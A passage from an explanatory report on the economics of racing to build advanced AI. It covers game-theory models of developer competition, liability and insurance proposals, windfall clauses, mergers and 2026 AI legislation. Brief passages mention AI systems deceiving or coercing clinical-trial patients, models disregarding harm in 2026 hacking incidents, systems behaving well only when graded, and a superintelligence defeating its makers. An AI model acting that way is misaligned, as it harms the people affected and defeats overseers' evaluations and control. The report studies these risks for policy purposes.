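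which rises with the number of developers *N*. A developer in a crowded field expects to lose anyway, so it has little to protect. The last row of the table gives the results. Whether more competitors help or hurt in Polborn's model thus depends on the same question as the objection from dead customers, namely whether the people in charge care about staying alive.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, so the labs' dangers add up. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab contributes a smaller share of it as more labs enter, so each races harder. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may slow down as more enter, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

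Even if no developer changes its behaviour, the total risk depends heavily on whether the developers' risks are shared or independent. Suppose each of ten developers builds a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the only uncertainty is whether the technology they all use is fatal at the level they reach, as in Polborn's model, the total chance is still 5%. If the ten systems fail independently, it is about 40%.

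In the hacking incidents of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed a similar disregard for harm, which suggests that the companies' training methods share a weakness. But Anthropic's configuration mistake was its own, and every additional developer is another organisation that can make such a mistake.

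## When shared danger makes rivals hold back

Two developers who face a 30% chance of catastrophe would each stop if they were sure that the other would, so an agreement to stop needs only trust. At a 12% chance, a developer could still gain by building while its rival waited, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. Economists treat these situations as different games.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

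Suppose two developers each choose once between building a very capable system and holding back. If both hold back, each gets *R*, the reward. If only one builds, it gets *T*, the temptation, and its rival gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. If both build, each gets *P*, the punishment.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, as in the earlier example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and both developers build. In a stag hunt, *R* is larger than *T*, but *P* is still larger than *S*, so each developer does best by doing what its rival does. This makes both holding back and both building equilibria. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter goes for the stag if he trusts the others to do the same, and otherwise settles for a hare.

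The earlier race for a prize of 10, with a catastrophe at −50, can be either game, depending on the chance of catastrophe *q*. Losing safely and a joint pause are both still worth 0, so the payoffs are

- *R* = 0
- *T* = 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 10 − 60*q*
- *P* = 5(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 5 − 55*q*
- *S* = −50*q*

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone (*T*) | Both hold back (*R*) | Both build (*P*) | Hold back alone (*S*) | Game |
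|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 0 | 2.25 | −2.5 | Deadlock |
| 12% | 2.8 | 0 | −1.6 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | −8 | 0 | −11.5 | −15 | Stag hunt |

When the risk of disaster is below about 9% (5/55), both developers expect to gain from the race and prefer it to a joint pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. From 9% to 17%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 17%, a developer loses by building if its rival holds back, and the game is a stag hunt.

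To find the upper cutoff for any prize *W* and loss *D*, consider a developer whose rival has stopped. If it builds, it gains *W* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*. It breaks even when (1 − *q*)*W* = *qD*, which gives

*q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Here that is 10/60, or about 17%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, describes this change from one game to the other. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so losing safely would be worth −10 here. Two evenly matched racers then have an expected payoff of zero even if the race is safe, and the deadlock disappears. But the upper cutoff stays at 17%, because a developer whose rival has stopped can't come second. People who argue for racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose, but in this model that fear can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's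 dilemma.

The cutoff does depend on how the prize compares with the loss. Suppose again that a company worth $100 billion would be worth $300 billion after a safe release, a prize of $200 billion. If its thousand owners value their lives at $10 million each, a catastrophe would cost them $110 billion, including the company. If a rival had stopped, they would still build as long as the danger was below 65%. If they instead value their lives at $5 trillion in total, the cutoff is below 4%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have put the danger at 10% or more. At 10%, owners who value their lives at $10 million each would break an agreement to stop, while owners who value them at $5 trillion in total would keep it.

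A commenter under the post adds that the person in charge might expect winning to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If that made the prize as large as the loss, the cutoff would rise to 50%.

### How much trust a stag hunt takes

In a stag hunt, a developer has to guess what its rival will do. Holding back is better by *R* − *T* if the rival also holds back, and worse by *P* − *S* if the rival builds. So the developer should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above

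(*P* − *S*)/((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

At a 20% danger, a developer needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back. At 30% it needs only 30% confidence, and at 50% only 11%. A worse catastrophe also lowers the confidence needed. If the loss were 100 instead of 50, the confidence needed at a 30% danger would fall from 30% to 13%. The fear of coming second doesn't affect the type of game, but it raises the confidence needed. If losing safely were worth −10, the developer would need 47% confidence at a 30% danger.

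*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. It assumes, as advocates of racing do, that a superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. It could gain such a lead only by improving very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And a rival that saw it coming might attack before it was finished. Two states that believed all this would both prefer restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

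In Katzke and Futerman's example of a failure of trust, the United States is about to build such a system, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. It builds the system because it thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if cheating remained possible. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this because the data centres involved are too large to hide, though they accept that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites.

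Trusting a rival to act sensibly doesn't help if the rival sees less danger. Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other puts it at 5%. The optimist expects to gain 7 by building alone, so it builds even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. The pessimist then expects −11.5 if it builds and −15 if it holds back, so it builds too. The race is a stag hunt only if both developers are worried.

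Less trust is needed if the loser's system is dangerous too. So far, only the winner's system could kill everyone. Suppose instead that each developer's system has an independent 30% chance of doing so. If the rival builds, staying out is still worth −15, but joining raises the total danger to 51% and is worth about −23. Each developer then does better by holding back, whatever the other does, which game theorists call harmony. If each system's chance is 12%, one developer builds and the other stays out. Building alone is worth 2.8, but joining a rival is worth −7.4, compared with −6 for staying out.

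In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a large lead can also give the two developers different incentives, so that the leader holds back while the laggard races. A developer that holds back takes every precaution but can still win. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe does twice as much harm as the prize is worth. By racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected result from 0.12 to 0.21 times the prize's value. The leader's best reply is still to hold back, because it would probably win anyway and its own system would then be safe. If a catastrophe did five times as much harm as the prize is worth, the laggard would hold back too.

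### Time to respond

Developers that choose only once can't react to each other's choices. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares a single choice with a repeated one. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *V*₁ and the other gets *V*₂. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops from one half to *x*.

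A country that accelerates alone therefore expects to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*V*₁ − *V*₂) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. Suppose the first country gets 100, the second gets 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 16, so if *c* is 10, both countries accelerate.

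Now suppose they choose again every year until AGI arrives, with a 10% chance of arrival each year. Each country keeps to the baseline pace as long as the other does, but accelerates permanently once the other breaks the agreement, a strategy called a grim trigger. Breaking the agreement gives a country an advantage for only one year, which matters only if AGI arrives that year, so the expected gain falls from 16 to 1.6. The loss is still 10, because both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore possible under the same payoffs that ruled it out in a single choice.

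But this calculation assumes that both paces bring in the same income before AGI arrives. If accelerating together earned each country 2 more per year than holding back together, each would give up 18 by holding back over the nine years they can expect without AGI. That is more than the cost of 10, so restraint fails. This is a serious problem for companies, because a better model earns more money as soon as it goes on sale.

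*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds the same tension in the contest between the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make it worse. But risks that accumulate over time and threaten both countries could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

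*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes the income a firm gains from faster progress. A firm's profit is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own progress, *B* is its rival's, and α and β are the weights on each. Each firm can change its speed at any time, to any level between 0 and 1.

Safety research and institutions also progress, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Their progress sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no danger. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that rises with how far above it that firm is, and the less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because the leading system remains risky until the threshold catches up with it.

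Pacing in this model means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*. If two equal firms start there and both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but a disaster could end them at any moment. For the value of future profits, a constant hazard works like an addition to the interest rate. Both firms therefore do better by pacing if the hazard is larger than the growth they give up, which is

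(1 − *g*)(α − β).

The cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival will race forever. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profits at the rate β whatever the firm does, so by slowing down the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, so a leading firm gains by pacing for a while if the hazard is larger than (1 − *g*)α.

In a real race, the hazard would rise as the firms got further ahead of safety work. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising hazard as a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same as one with the rising hazard. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

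| Effective hazard | Is racing by both firms an equilibrium? | Is pacing by both firms an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lowest region is like the deadlock, since both firms earn more by racing. The middle region is a stag hunt. No region corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma, because whenever both firms would be better off pacing, they can sustain it. A firm that speeds up gains very little before its rival notices and speeds up too.

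The hazards and the profit growth in this example are both enormous. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in one unit of time, and profits grow by a factor of 2.7 in that time if both firms race. In a more ordinary case, profits might grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% a year with pacing. Pacing would then be an equilibrium only if the danger from racing reached about 8% a year. At 5% a year, two firms that cared only about money would race until a disaster stopped them. In the model, pacing can be an equilibrium at lower risks only if the owners also value their own lives or other people's.

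### When a leader waits for its rival

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. By waiting, the leader gives up an advantage that raises its profits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the follower will do once it catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the region where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of profit it earns now. If it paces until the follower catches up and both firms then race, its future profits are worth 0.3396. If both firms then pace instead, the same formulas give about 0.37. So the leader waits only if the follower will pace after catching up.

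The leader also does not wait if safety work is far behind. A long pause would give up much growth while the existing system remained dangerous, and the leader would rather keep its lead. Pacing is therefore easier to start before the firms have gone far above the threshold.

Firms give up less by pacing when safety work is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, which on its own would encourage firms to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect outweighs the second if the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate as the gap widens. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, two firms that expect each other to race can keep racing even if safety work moves almost as fast as they do.

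Patience helps because the greatest dangers of a race come late. A firm that heavily discounts the future gives most weight to early profits, which it earns while the gap is still small. If the hazard were the same at every point above the threshold, patience would not change the cutoffs.

In the model, the speed of safety work does not depend on what the firms do. If a race also draws researchers and computing power away from safety, *g* falls and both cutoffs rise. Racing would then make it harder to return to pacing.

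### Hidden progress and slow news

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden models, a fixed delay passes before a new system produces profit and danger and becomes visible to the rival. The rival can't erase a secretly built lead by racing later.

The greater the danger, the longer the delay at which firms can still sustain pacing. With the same α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If 0.61 units were a year, 0.09 would be less than two months. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing however open they are, and above the upper one, they can sustain it whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting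 outside evaluators who track their internal models.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, the danger comes only from advancing, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop if its rival had already stopped at the same capability level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

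The firms still take large risks before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative examples, a firm whose rival never made any progress would stop after running a 44% chance of disaster. Two competing firms can go on until the chance reaches 78%, even with perfect information about each other. The firms in this model care only about profit, so they stop when the next step is no longer worth the risk to their profits, and by then they have usually taken many risky steps.

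Stopping first is less attractive when news of a stop travels slowly. The firm that stops falls behind, and its rival's progress can still destroy it until the rival notices and stops too. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain, even in cases where firms with perfect information would have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each think their rival might not be rational, but a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

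At moderate levels of trust, a limited improvement in information can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Once news travels fast enough, a firm can again safely stop first.

### When a shared loss deters and when it cancels out

Tan's cancellation effect also occurs in the stag hunt, even though a worse catastrophe made restraint more likely there. If the rival builds, the term −50*q* appears in both of the developer's payoffs and cancels out. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q* by building and 0 by holding back, so the loss counts in full against building.

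In Abraham and colleagues' model, the cost *c* can also deter a country from accelerating, but only while its rival is still at the baseline pace. Once the rival has accelerated, the country will pay *c* whatever it does, so it accelerates however large *c* is.

Developers will usually be somewhere between these extremes, unsure whether their restraint would change anything. Suppose a rival will certainly build if the developer builds, but will hold back with probability *k* if it sees the developer hold back. Holding back then avoids the catastrophe's expected cost, *qD*, with probability *k*. The developer gives up an even chance of the prize, worth 5(1 − *q*). It should hold back if

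*kqD* > 5(1 − *q*).

With a danger of 30% and a loss of 50, *k* has to be above 23%. If the loss is 500, 2.3% is enough. If *k* is exactly zero, the size of the loss doesn't matter, which is Tan's result. But if there is any chance that a developer's restraint will lead its rival to hold back too, a large enough loss makes restraint worthwhile. Tan's cancellation is therefore correct when the rival can't be influenced, but a poor guide otherwise.

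Tan addresses this difference, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while Tan describes deployment during the race, when the rival accelerates by default. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms may already be racing, but they can still slow down and see each other do so. So the disagreement is mostly about whether there is still time to respond.

The disagreement is also partly about verification. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution early on. A leader that could confirm its rival was years from deployment would effectively have no competitor, and would weigh the full harm of a catastrophe before deploying. Near the end of the race, Tan expects the same monitoring to cause a rush to deploy, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may release an unsafe system first. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face such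 a moment, because their race has no finish line and a small lead never decides it.

The outcome also depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Tan's players expect a race, whereas pacing requires each firm to expect its rival to match its restraint. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. A firm that expects a race, for example, will start one. We can't determine from the theory which expectation the heads of AI companies hold.

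A threat can also give a rival a reason to stop. Firms in these models threaten only to race, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers states that threaten to disable each other's most advanced projects. Such threats would slow both sides, but they risk military escalation and probably wouldn't stop progress permanently. No company could lawfully carry out a comparable threat.

Companies that sell one model after another and can test each other's products are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms than Tan's. That could change if one model offered a decisive advantage. The two countries that held back when AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year would race if the chance were 90%, because a country that broke the agreement would then gain 14.4 and lose only 10. If they could foresee that year, they might start racing before it arrived. Abraham and colleagues point out that when players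 repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, each expects the other to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it or, by the same logic, in any earlier round.

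## What liability, profit-sharing and mergers do to the incentive

In the race models, developers choose how fast to go based on what they stand to gain or lose, so changing those amounts should change their speed. Economists and lawyers have proposed making developers pay for the harm they cause, sharing the winner's profits, and reducing the number of competitors.

### Why a firm can't lose more than it owns

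Liability is the standard remedy for an externality. If a factory must pay for every spill, its owner has a reason to buy a safety valve even when most of the damage falls on the town. But this works only if the factory has the money. Lawyers call people or firms judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court awards against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage just like one that does $30,000.

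Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a survivable disaster that would do $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. The developer can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $10 billion, and it won't spend more than that to remove the risk. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

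Making a developer liable for human extinction would give it no further reason to be careful. Extinction would already destroy its business and kill its owners, and no court would be left to hold it liable. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by making developers liable for smaller disasters whose survivors could sue.

The incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an $8 billion precaution would cut the chance of the $100 trillion disaster from 2% to 1.5%, reducing society's expected loss by $500 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected payment from $20 billion to $15 billion. That saves the developer $5 billion, less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't buy it. Under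 negligence, if courts count the precaution as reasonable care, the developer buys it because doing so eliminates the entire $20 billion expected payment.

Negligence law is much less useful against the decision to build a dangerous system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Under current US law, refraining from building the system doesn't count as such a precaution.

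### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes applying strict liability to advanced AI, as courts already do to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. This doesn't address disasters too large for anyone to pay for, which he says account for most of the expected harm. He would make developers pay for those disasters in advance, through punitive damages when a related but smaller accident happens.

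He describes an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. The system was misaligned, and people were lucky to find out before it did more harm. The court would make the developer compensate the patients and also pay for the risk it took that the same system would do something far worse.

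*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one victim's share of these damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the larger danger. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they cut the larger danger by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ over all the accidents that courts can compensate.

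The last part of the formula is there because, without it, developers might prevent the accidents that get them sued but not fix the fatal fault.

If releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the developer should expect to pay a millionth of what extinction would cost. At $1 million for each of 8 billion lives, that is $8 billion, which a trillion-dollar company can afford. But if the chance of an accident that led to a lawsuit was only one in ten, the award would have to be $80 billion to deter the developer as much. If the chance was one in a thousand, the award would have to be $8 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A 1% risk of extinction would also make it judgment-proof, since the award would have to be at least $80 trillion. The proposal is therefore weakest against the most dangerous systems and those that give the least warning. In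 a comment under his first post, Weil accepts that it wouldn't work well if warning accidents are rare, or if the people in charge expect them to be.

A jury would also need to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a disaster, estimate the chance that it is capable of each one and the chance that it would act on that capability, and add up the expected harm. The jury would base its estimate on what a reasonable person could have known when the developer trained or released the system. In a case over the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, lawyers could put a price on the damage to the company, but they would struggle to prove how likely the same models were to kill everyone.

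US courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to adopt his plan. Developers would also know the rule in advance under a statute, whereas judges can announce one only once a case reaches them.

Even a perfect liability rule would miss some of the harm from racing. A lab that advances the most capable systems may push its rivals to hurry and take less care. A post for the Institute for Law & AI concludes that courts couldn't sensibly hold the first lab responsible for what its rivals then do.

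### Insurance and deposits

Damages can't deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe, because it doesn't expect to pay them. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more capable systems. An insurer has reason to be more sceptical than the developer, because it would have to pay if the developer were wrong. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for $100 trillion of cover is $1 trillion, the developer's entire worth. If the developer could convince the insurer that the risk was 0.01%, the premium would be $10 billion.

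No insurer could pay out $100 trillion, so the cover would have to be much smaller. Insurance can also make a firm more careless. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its operators, better training doesn't lower the premium, and the utility no longer has its own $200 million at stake. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) likewise finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens the incentive when they can't. An AI insurer could check whether a developer had run a test, but would struggle to tell whether the system behaved well only because it was being graded.

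Tan proposes that a developer deposit the money with an independent custodian before release, and lose it if they release a system without a safety certificate. Tan argues that this would deter even releases that would cause extinction, because the same misalignment could instead cause a survivable disaster, and a developer can't tell in advance which would happen.

The deposit also counters Tan's cancellation effect, because only the player that deploys can lose it. In the earlier example, each system has a 70% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 50 and deployment costs 1. Without a deposit, the players deploy once the prize reaches 1.4. With a deposit of 100, which the deployer loses in a catastrophe, they wait until the prize reaches 44.3, when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together. Tan finds that, in general, the deposit should be twice what a catastrophe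 costs one player.

The factor of two comes from counting only two victims. If the deposit also had to cover everyone else's losses, it would be far larger, and Tan admits that even the smaller sum is more than any company or state could post. A partial deposit still raises the threshold, though a player that expects total dominance may be willing to lose the money.

Tan's description also differs from the formula in that the player loses the deposit for any uncertified release, not only if the system proves misaligned. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 30 has the same effect as the earlier deposit of 100, which is lost only 30% of the time. The arrangement then works more like a licence backed by a fine, and its value depends on whether the certifier can recognise a dangerous system.

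In Choi and colleagues' model, a lone developer that receives only part of the benefit makes the right choice when it is liable for the same share of the harm. If customers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the developer should pay for a fifth of any damage. For a $100 trillion disaster, that is $20 trillion, still twenty times what the developer in the example owns. Even with the right level of liability, two competing firms may release too early because each wants the advantage of being first.

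### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a developer's promise, made before anyone has won the race, to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race and finds that it can also make the race safer.

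Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *d* measure how the firms feel about the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity, *e*, by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

Lower enmity leads firms to take more precautions. The table uses the paper's formulas for two firms that know each other's capability, with µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2.

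| Share given away | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

The firms gain from giving away the prize because they avoid so many disasters. They would agree to give away all of it as long as *d* was at most about 0.42. The clause is more attractive in more dangerous races, since firms expect to gain less from racing without it.

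Once the firms know who is ahead, a smaller pledge can be enough. Without a pledge, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.6 in this example. If it pledges 45% of the prize, it can choose complete safety without being overtaken, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91.

But the clause has no effect if the owners care only about their own money. They then value a donation no more than a disaster, so *d* is 1 and the fraction above is 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize. They compete for a smaller prize, but they still get nothing if they lose, so they take the same risks. Owners who value their lives at ten times the prize, however, would agree to the clause even if they didn't care about the causes that received the money. In a race with a µ of 1, giving away the whole prize would remove a 9% chance of disaster and raise their expected payoff from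 0.87 to 0.91.

Firms can avoid signing alone by making the clause binding only once every competitor has joined. Enforcing it is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. This matters because the clause reduces the pressure to race only if rivals believe the winner will honor it.

Tan considers giving part of the prize directly to the loser. If the loser's share is *S*, the chance of a safe system is π and deployment costs *I*, the players deploy once the prize reaches

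*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

With the same numbers as before, giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises this threshold only from 1.4 to 2.9. The loser's share must be about 48% to raise it to 44.3. The shares must be almost equal because being first remains worthwhile as long as the extra profit covers the small cost of deploying. If deployment cost 10 instead of 1, a share of 37.5% would be enough to make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together.

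If the winner splits the prize exactly in half, nobody gains by going first, and each player would rather let the other pay for deployment. The players might then never release a system worth having. Tan prefers to err in this direction because delay does limited harm, unlike extinction. Both models also assume that the winner can divide the prize, which is easy with money but not with the military or political power that a very capable system might bring.

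### Fewer or slower developers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can make a race safer. In the simplified version of their race described earlier, merging five firms into two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 11.8% to 7.7%. But in Polborn's earlier model, a merger makes the race more dangerous if the owners value their lives well above the prize. A competition authority would need to know which model better describes the real race before approving a merger on safety grounds.

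A limit on computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because extra resources can make those firms safer. A UChicago Harris article (2026) quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

The article also says that a firm can benefit from a convincing promise to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. In the simplified race, two firms would each normally put 7.7% of their resources into speed. If one commits to 4%, the other does best by cutting its share to 5.8%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 5.1%, and the expected results rise from 0.8 for each firm to 1.4 for the one that made the promise and 3.0 for its rival. Each would therefore prefer the other to make the promise. The promise also has to be hard to break, because once the rival has slowed to 5.8%, the firm that made the promise would do better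 by speeding up again.

A cautious public developer could play the same role without needing anyone's trust. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to take more care. In the simplified race, if it replaces one of the two firms and puts 4% into speed, the danger falls to 5.1%, as before. If it enters as a third developer, the private firms raise the share they put into speed to 8.4%, and the danger barely changes, at 7.6%.

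Full consolidation would leave one developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams inside a single project might still race each other, and that competition can also encourage safety. Rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project would also concentrate power and could leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI. A monopoly would still leave the gap between private and social loss that led the lone developer in the earlier example to risk extinction for $500 billion.

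### Agreements to slow down

Developers could remain separate companies and agree to slow down, but competition law makes this difficult. The United States and the European Union generally forbid competitors to agree to restrict output, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. A joint promise to delay better models looks much like one, even if the motive is safety.

A company is normally allowed to slow down on its own, including when it sees a rival do so, so the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model does not require an unlawful agreement. But firms can pace themselves more easily if they know about each other's unreleased models, and competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that exchange plans. Choi and colleagues note that several authorities have published reports on competition in AI, but that none has systematically examined how that competition affects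 safety.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange for labs to share computing power and data, and charge them a fee to fund safety research. Because cooperation speeds up progress, the fee would have to cover the added danger. Labs that cheated would lose access to later deals. The result assumes that direct deals between labs are expensive to arrange. The intermediary would also have to start before capabilities were advancing too fast.

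A government could avoid the legal problem by ordering every developer to slow down, since obeying a law isn't collusion. The common objection is that such rules protect the leading companies, and some clearly could. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring the owner to hold $2 million in assets would exclude people who could easily pay for the expected damage. A large deposit or insurance requirement for AI would similarly exclude newcomers, while Google could meet it more easily.

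In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, keeping newcomers out helps make the race safer, so a rule could both protect incumbents and reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation not only out of public spirit but also because common limits relieve the pressure on them to cut safety. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule is good. It is more useful to ask which companies the rule slows. A limit on how fast the most capable systems advance restrains the leaders, while a high entry fee mostly restrains everyone else.

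### The law in December 2026

The US Congress is considering three major AI proposals but has passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Weil's approach because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two, it would let the government block dangerous models.

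How much to rely on liability is still in dispute. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil argued for making it the central pillar of AI governance. Amodei wants to keep liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, but thinks regulation is also needed and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability isn't enough on its own.

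Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion, which is small beside a $500 billion prize. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost such a company far more than the fine.

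## What AI companies and players of race experiments have done

The firms in most of the race models care only about profit and respond to what their rivals do. AI companies' legal structures, promises and releases, and experiments in which people race each other for small sums of money, give some evidence of whether real developers behave this way.

### Who controls the leading developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Such companies pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit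 corporation could have considered how he would run it.

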